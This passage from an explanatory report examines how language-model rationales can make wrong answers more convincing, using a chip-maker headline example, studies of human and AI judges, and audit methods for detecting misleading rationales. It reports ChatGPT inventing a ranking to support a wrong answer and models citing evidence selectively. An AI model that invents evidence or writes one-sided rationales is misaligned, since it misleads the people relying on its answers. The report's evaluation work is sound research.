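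So readers who have the evidence may still believe a wrong explanation. The ten passages contained nearly 1,900 words on average, and people who had them spent about two and a half minutes on each claim, compared with one minute for those who had only the explanation. Perhaps evidence helps most when it is short enough to compare with the explanation point by point. Warren and colleagues warn that an explanation could persuade people by quoting evidence out of context, and that this may be harder to notice in longer documents.

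### When the rationale gives itself away

Readers can sometimes see a flaw without outside evidence because the explanation contradicts itself. This was true of three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' study. According to one, over two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which makes Brazil's share only about half.

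People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, 83.3% when it didn't, and 73.2% when there was no explanation. Contradictions seem to cancel out an explanation's persuasive effect, but the difference between 69.7% and 73.2% is too small to show that a contradictory explanation helps people catch errors better than no explanation. The contradictions also occurred by accident and affected only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

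Si and colleagues found the same kind of clue in the reasons participants gave. When people who saw only ChatGPT's explanation correctly overruled it, 40.7% of their reasons cited a contradiction. For example, one claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, but explained that Hughes had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx, which is in New York.

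A contradicting word in a rationale could help readers in the same way, unless the model explains it away, as GPT-4o did with the executive's short hours. As models get better at writing consistent rationales, readers will probably find fewer contradictions.

### Arguing both sides

A two-sided rationale deliberately includes the opposing evidence. In Si and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT wrote one argument that the claim was true and another that it was false. Showing people both arguments instead of a one-sided explanation raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the verdict was right. Both changes were statistically significant.

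Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the error rate e. If all mistakes are equally costly, two-sided rationales improve overall accuracy when:

21 × e > 14 × (1 − e)

This is true only if the model is wrong more than 40% of the time. For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, the two-sided version would let people judge about 10 more of its errors correctly per 1,000 claims, but they would misjudge 133 more of the claims it got right. Accepting a wrong verdict would have to be about 13 times as bad as rejecting a right one to justify using the two-sided version.

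The two-sided version also hid the model's verdict, and that change alone may explain part of both effects. Palod and colleagues showed the answer and still found that people accepted wrong answers least often with two-sided rationales, though that result may be due to chance. Palta and colleagues' paired arguments made correct answers less believable.

Participants in Si and colleagues' study most often said they chose the side that seemed more convincing (41.8% of their reasons). Another 26.9% of the reasons were that both arguments ended up supporting the same answer. ChatGPT sometimes couldn't argue for the wrong side, so readers could tell which side was right. It wrote these arguments in the summer of 2023, and a newer model might argue for either side without difficulty.

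ChatGPT also made up evidence to support a wrong answer. To defend a claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins, it stated the ranking as fact, while its opposing argument correctly put him fifth. A reader without a source could not tell which number was right. Two-sided rationales for a headline avoid much of this problem if both sides quote the headline, because readers can check whether the quoted words are there.

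Showing readers a second answer without evidence may not be enough to help them catch an error. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that seeing a model's top two answers to questions it was unsure about made people more accurate when the model's first choice was right, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy when it was wrong.

### What the reader already knows

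Knowledge of a topic can help readers catch an error, but it can also mislead them. Many of Si and colleagues' participants trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. But when people wrongly rejected a correct explanation, 46.4% of their reasons were personal knowledge or guesses. One person accepted a false claim about a music room in Alcatraz prison because they half-remembered a tour.

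Confidence makes people less likely to accept a model's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. In a separate picture-puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people who disagreed with the model switched to its answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 35.9% of the time when they were most confident.

In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with the help of two AI systems, and a team's skill at answering didn't predict its skill at using the systems. When one system agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to switch to the right answer 64.5% of the time. A reader who already leans towards Sci/Tech may likewise stick with that answer after reading the hardware rationale and stop looking for other evidence.

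### Rereading the headline

The chip maker's headline is easy to check because it has only ten words, and one of them is "shares". But a reader who checks only whether the rationale is accurate will find "chip" and "processor" in the headline and may conclude that the label is right. Fok and Weld make a similar point about sentiment classification, where highlighted words can reassure people without showing that the label is correct. The hardware rationale doesn't contradict itself, so a reader can discover its flaw only by asking which words it leaves out. Asking readers to find the best evidence for a different label would therefore be more useful than asking them to check the rationale.

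A reader who finds "shares" still can't tell which label is right without knowing how to weigh it against "processor". The choice between Business and Sci/Tech depends partly on how the news site defines them. A written rule, such as "stories about a company's share price belong under Business", would let readers check the label. Expertise in computer chips wouldn't help, and could make Sci/Tech seem more natural.

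In a full article, the sentence about the shares might be several paragraphs down, and a busy reader could treat the rationale as a summary and not read that far. The news site could then show a two-sided rationale, adding the strongest words for the second most likely label, each linked to its place in the text so that readers can check it quickly. As with other two-sided rationales, this would lead some readers to reject a correct label, for example if a correctly labelled laptop review came with "price" as evidence for Business.

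To limit that drawback, the site could show the opposing words only when the model is unsure, much as Si and colleagues suggest showing source passages when an explanation is likely to be wrong. But when the model is confident and wrong, readers would see only the one-sided rationale, even though they most need the opposing evidence then.

An experiment could test how much access to the text matters. All readers would see the same wrong labels, half of them with the rationale. Within each half, some would see the headline, some the full article, and some neither. If being able to check the text protects readers, amplification should be largest when they see neither and smallest when they see the headline. Comparing the headline and full-article groups would show how much of that protection is lost when "shares" is harder to find.

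## Can an automatic check flag misleading rationales?

Automatic checks can detect some of a language model's errors from its rationales, but how well they work varies a lot from task to task. Most of them predict only whether an answer is wrong. That isn't enough to identify a misleading rationale, because a wrong answer can come with a rationale that persuades nobody.

In an audit, an evaluator runs the model on texts whose true labels are known. The evaluator can then pick out the errors, see which cues favoured the wrong label and measure whether the rationales made that label more convincing. In live use, a news site has only the headline, the predicted label and the rationale. Without the true label, it can't tell whether "processor" is a misleading cue, so it can only compare the predicted label with the other possible labels and estimate the risk of an error. The site also needs an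 audit first, because it can't measure how well a live check works without known errors.

### Adding up the cues

One check uses the reference classifier's word weights. The evaluator adds up what the words in the rationale contribute to each candidate label, then does the same for the words that the rationale leaves out. With the invented weights from earlier, the sums for the chip maker's headline are as follows (World and Sports score lower):

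| Words in the headline | Business | Sci/Tech | Lead for Sci/Tech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned: chip, processor, new | −1.69 | +3.19 | +4.88 |
| Left out: shares, fall, court | +3.86 | −1.33 | −5.19 |
| All six | +2.17 | +1.86 | −0.31 |

Being one-sided is not a good reason to flag this rationale, because a correct rationale can be almost as one-sided. The wrong rationale cites strong evidence for Sci/Tech and omits even stronger evidence for Business. If the model had correctly answered Business and cited "a fall in the company's shares", the cited words would give Business a lead of 4.74, and the omitted words would give Sci/Tech a lead of 4.43.

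The bottom row separates the two cases, with Business leading by 0.31. That row shows the reference classifier's prediction for the headline, which the evaluator could have obtained without reading any rationale.

### Why a difference in averages isn't enough

Patil reports average coverage and scatter plots, which show that rationales for right and wrong predictions differ as groups, but the groups may overlap too much for anyone to classify a single rationale. On AG News, rationales mention an average of 15.4% of the listed contradicting words when the prediction is right and 24.7% when it is wrong. If each of the five listed words independently had that chance of being mentioned, a check that flagged every rationale with at least two of them would catch 36% of the errors but also flag 17% of the right predictions.

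A stricter threshold would flag fewer errors and fewer right predictions. An ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of errors caught against the share of right predictions flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under the curve, or AUROC, summarises it in one number. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) defines AUROC as the chance that a detector scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. For a check that looks for errors, it is the chance that a random incorrect answer scores above a random correct one. Either way, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In the example with five words, the AUROC is about 0.64.

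The evaluator should calculate the curve on held-out errors, meaning errors not used to choose the word lists or the threshold. Otherwise the check may fit only the peculiarities of the errors used to build it.

### Asking for the opposite case

Ajwani and colleagues recommend asking for rationales that support several alternative answers, to offset a model's selective use of facts. An evaluator can use the same idea as a check. The evaluator picks the label that the reference classifier scores highest apart from the predicted one, here Business. In separate sessions, with the same instructions and length limit, the language model explains why the headline belongs under Sci/Tech and why it belongs under Business. A judge then compares the two explanations without knowing which label the model originally chose. The judge should see them in both orders, since language models used as judges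 can favour an answer because of its position.

The rationale for Business might be, "The story reports a fall in a company's shares after a court ruling." Both rationales cite real evidence, and the word weights score them almost equally, so a person should decide. For a report on a football match, there would be little evidence to cite for Business, and the label Sports would remain.

The comparison finds texts that could reasonably have either label, and the model will have labelled many of these correctly. It could also miss an error if the model argues badly for the true label. Fluency alone is little evidence that an argument is right, since GPT-4o wrote arguments both for and against every answer in the study by Palta and colleagues. The judge should therefore look at the wording in the headline that supports each argument, and ignore how well the argument is written.

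How well a judge detects misleading explanations also depends on the question it is asked. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three language models judged explanations of why someone's request had been denied. When asked whether the reasons were true, they accepted nearly every explanation, and their ratings barely tracked the explanations' fidelity (AUROC 0.54 to 0.56). The AUROC was higher when they were asked whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request allowed: 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna, 0.92 for Gemma-4-31B, but only 0.67 for Qwen3.8-27B.

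Every statement in the hardware rationale is true, so a judge asked whether the rationale is true would pass it. It would be better to ask the judge which label fits the whole headline, including the words the rationale omits. But no exact rule determines which section a story belongs in, so a judge is unlikely to do as well as GPT-6 Luna did there.

### Measuring the push on a proxy reader

A proxy reader is a language model that stands in for a person. It sees the headline and the label Sci/Tech, and the evaluator records the probability p₀ that it accepts the label. In a new session, it sees the same things plus the rationale and accepts with probability p₁. Unlike a person, it doesn't remember its first answer. The rationale's push is the change in log-odds:

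push = ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

If the probability rises from 0.40 to 0.60, the odds rise from 0.67 to 1.5 and the push is 0.81. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 is only 5 percentage points, but the odds again roughly double, so the push is nearly as large, at 0.75. Log-odds therefore allow a fairer comparison between labels that looked doubtful at first and labels that already looked likely.

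Ajwani and colleagues obtained each proxy reader's probabilities for the ratings 1, 3 and 5 but kept only the most probable rating. This hides any effect too small to change the rating. On one task, Mixtral gave every answer the same rating after the explanation, though its probabilities may well have varied. Agreement between proxy readers was also low, with a Cohen's kappa never above 0.1, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An evaluator should therefore use several proxy readers, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* did with its five predictors, and check their results against people's decisions.

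An audit can estimate amplification for these proxy readers by averaging the push on wrong labels. A large push in live use isn't a sign of error, since a good rationale for a correct label should also persuade.

### How far explanations sway model judges

Language models are easily persuaded themselves. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 models judge answers to questions about pictures, such as charts and medical scans. The 180 answers, 96 of them wrong, stayed the same while the explanations changed. On average, the models accepted:

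| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.6% | 76.7% |
| Plain justification | 70.3% | 87.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 71.4% | 88.3% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 70.1% | 87.4% |

A plain justification raised acceptance of wrong answers by 12.7 points and of right answers by 10.7. The models became more likely to accept any answer (the response criterion, c, fell by 0.39), with no clear change in how well they distinguished right answers from wrong ones (d′). Their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the effect.

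Persuasive arguments, which used 41 techniques, worked no better than plain justifications. Generic text with no reasons, however, made the models slightly less accepting, and an explanation taken from another question made them much less so. On a separate set of pictures, the models rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation and 57.5% with one. Drawing a red box around the object named in the answer reduced the rejection rate to 50.3%. Highlighting "chip" and "processor" in the headline might have a similar effect.

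Two of the six proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although on the second set of pictures explanations made Luna accept more of them. Telling judges to decide conservatively, or to answer the question themselves first, helped on average. But the conservative instruction raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by 1.0, so an evaluator would have to test that instruction on each judge.

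Tu and colleagues found large differences between judges on text as well. They used 500 factual questions, of which the answering model got 23.2% right. These acceptance rates are calculated from their results:

| Judge | Wrong answers, without → with reasoning | Right answers, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.7% → 85.7% | 84.5% → 95.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1% → 23.4% | 91.4% → 75.0% |
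| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.6% → 7.6% | 90.5% → 56.0% |

Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can use the reasoning to find mistakes. But the two strong judges here also rejected many more right answers, and d′ fell from 1.49 to 1.40 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 1.88 to 1.59 for Claude, though both drops are small enough to be due to chance. The judges may just have become stricter. Even strong judges accepted more wrong answers when DeepSeek-V3.1 had written the reasoning.

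The effect a rationale has on a proxy reader therefore depends heavily on which model is used as the reader. Most rationales would look dangerous with Qwen3-8B but protective with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Finding errors from the rationale's wording

Other detectors learn from examples which wording tends to accompany errors. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had four language models label teachers' remarks in mathematics lessons, for example as "restating" what a student said, and explain each label. They then trained a classifier on the TF-IDF values of the rationales alone. It correctly judged whether the label was right for 81.1% of 6,110 held-out rationales.

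The abstract presents the detector's recall of 85.4% as a measure of how well it finds errors, but the results section treats it as the share of correct labels that the detector kept. If the second interpretation is right, the published figures imply that about 46% of the labels were wrong, and the detector would have caught about 76% of the errors and flagged about 15% of the correct labels.

These rates may be too optimistic. Ahtisham and colleagues appear to have divided the rationales at random, so the training and test data could contain different models' rationales about the same remark. The detector may also have identified which label a rationale supported and learned that some labels are often wrong. Separate detectors for each label avoid the second problem. Their F1 scores were 0.86 for "pressing for accuracy" but only 0.48 for "pressing for reasoning".

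Rationales for wrong labels were usually longer and contained more hedges, such as "might" and "could". But a hedged rationale is probably less persuasive, so a detector that relies on hedging may miss the confidently worded errors that mislead people most. Errors by Claude 4.5 Sonnet were harder to detect than those by GPT-5 and o3. Ahtisham and colleagues expect detection to become harder as models write more fluently.

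Results on other tasks are mostly weaker. In *CoRA*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to use a rationale's surface language to predict whether the answer was right. For three models without extra training, AUROC was 0.67 to 0.82 on mathematics but only 0.54 to 0.59 on medical questions and 0.50 to 0.61 on elementary science. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) compared a small model's confident right answers with its confident wrong ones. A classifier that used only what users could see reached 0.55, which was statistically equivalent to chance.

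A model's internal activity can be far more informative than its text. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a detector that read the internal states of Qwen2.5-3B reached an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.676 for the probability the model assigned to its own text. A larger model with 7 billion parameters yielded only 0.669. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a news site that rents its model won't have.

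### A simpler alarm

Any check on the rationale has to do better than a baseline that ignores the rationale and flags every prediction where the language model and the reference classifier choose different labels. This baseline would catch the error on the chip maker's headline, because the classifier labels it Business.

The alarm could be hard to beat on AG News. DeepSeek-R1 got 15.3% of the stories wrong, compared with 10.4% for Zhang and colleagues' logistic regression. If Patil's classifier is as accurate as that regression and makes the same mistake on half of DeepSeek-R1's errors, then per 1,000 stories the alarm would catch 76 or 77 of the 153 errors and raise at most 28 false alarms. About three in four alarms would be correct. With a classifier that good, the site might do better to use the classifier's labels and drop the language model.

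The alarm is much less useful when the language model is more accurate than the classifier. DeepSeek-R1 got only 3.5% of the film reviews wrong. If the classifier got 10% wrong and again shared half of the language model's errors, the alarm would catch 17 or 18 errors per 1,000 reviews and raise 82 or 83 false alarms.

A second language model can also help flag answers that are likely to be wrong. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how improbable the words of one model's answer were according to another model. On a broad multiple-choice test, this gave an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The second model didn't have to be more capable than the first. Comparing the first model's answer with one written by the second worked better still, but took at least ten times as much computation.

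The evaluator can test whether the rationale adds anything by using only texts on which the classifier and the language model agree. The simple alarm misses every error in these texts. Adding up the cues will probably help little, because it uses the same word weights as the classifier. A rival rationale or a proxy reader has a better chance of catching the errors because it adds another source of judgement.

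### When errors are rare

Suppose a check flags 60% of wrong predictions and 10% of right ones. The share of its flags that are correct depends on the language model's error rate e:

share of flags that are correct = 0.6e / [0.6e + 0.1(1 − e)]

At DeepSeek-R1's error rates, 1,000 predictions would give:

| | Film reviews (3.5% wrong) | News stories (15.3% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions flagged | 21 | 92 |
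| Wrong predictions missed | 14 | 61 |
| Right predictions flagged | 97 | 85 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 18% | 52% |

The check distinguishes right predictions from wrong ones equally well in both columns. On film reviews, it could flag only about 2% of the right predictions if half of its flags were to be correct.

About 82% of the error flags from Ahtisham and colleagues' detector would have been correct on their data, where nearly half of the labels were wrong. With the same detection rates, that would drop to about 48% on the news stories and 16% on the film reviews, where errors were less common.

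A flag that is correct 18% of the time can still save work. Checking the 118 flagged reviews will turn up 21 errors, compared with about four in 118 reviews chosen at random. Showing the flag to readers as a warning is riskier, because more than four in five warnings would be false and people might learn to ignore them. The share of flags that identify a misleading rationale is also below 18%, since some errors come with rationales that convince nobody.

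### An audit from start to finish

An evaluator could combine these checks as follows:

1. Run the language model on labelled texts and save each label with its rationale. At DeepSeek-R1's error rates, about 300 errors would take 2,000 news stories or 8,600 film reviews. Keep a comparison set of right predictions.
2. Ask people who haven't seen the model's answers to recheck the labels in both sets, and put doubtful items aside.
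3. Divide the items into a development set and a held-out set, keeping everything about the same text together. Choose word lists, prompts and thresholds on the development set only.
4. For content, record how many cues for the true label and for the predicted label each rationale mentions. Read a sample to see which ones the rationale dismisses, and compare errors with right predictions on similarly mixed texts.
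5. For cause, replace the cited cues and have the model label the text again several times. Compare the result with replacements of other words.
6. For effect, show people the same text and label with and without the rationale, and ask whether they accept the label. Include right labels. Give the same task to several proxy readers, and use their results in later audits only if they track people's decisions.
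7. Test each live check on the held-out set. Plot its ROC curve, compare it with the disagreement alarm and calculate how many of its flags would be correct at the error rate expected in use.

Having three people judge each error in each condition would give 900 judgements with the rationale and 900 without. That is enough to detect a difference of about 7 percentage points if the judgements are independent.

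The report on the audit should keep the three kinds of result apart. An invented one for 300 errors might read:

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Content | 190 rationales cited more evidence for the wrong label than for the true one |
| Cause | In 110 of those 190, replacing the cited cues changed the label more often than the control replacements did |
| Effect | People accepted the wrong label 8 points more often with the rationale (95% interval, 3 to 13) |

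The evaluator should also report the effect separately for the 190 one-sided rationales and the other 110. If the effect is 8 points in both groups, the cited cues probably aren't what persuades people, and a check that counts them would flag the wrong rationales.
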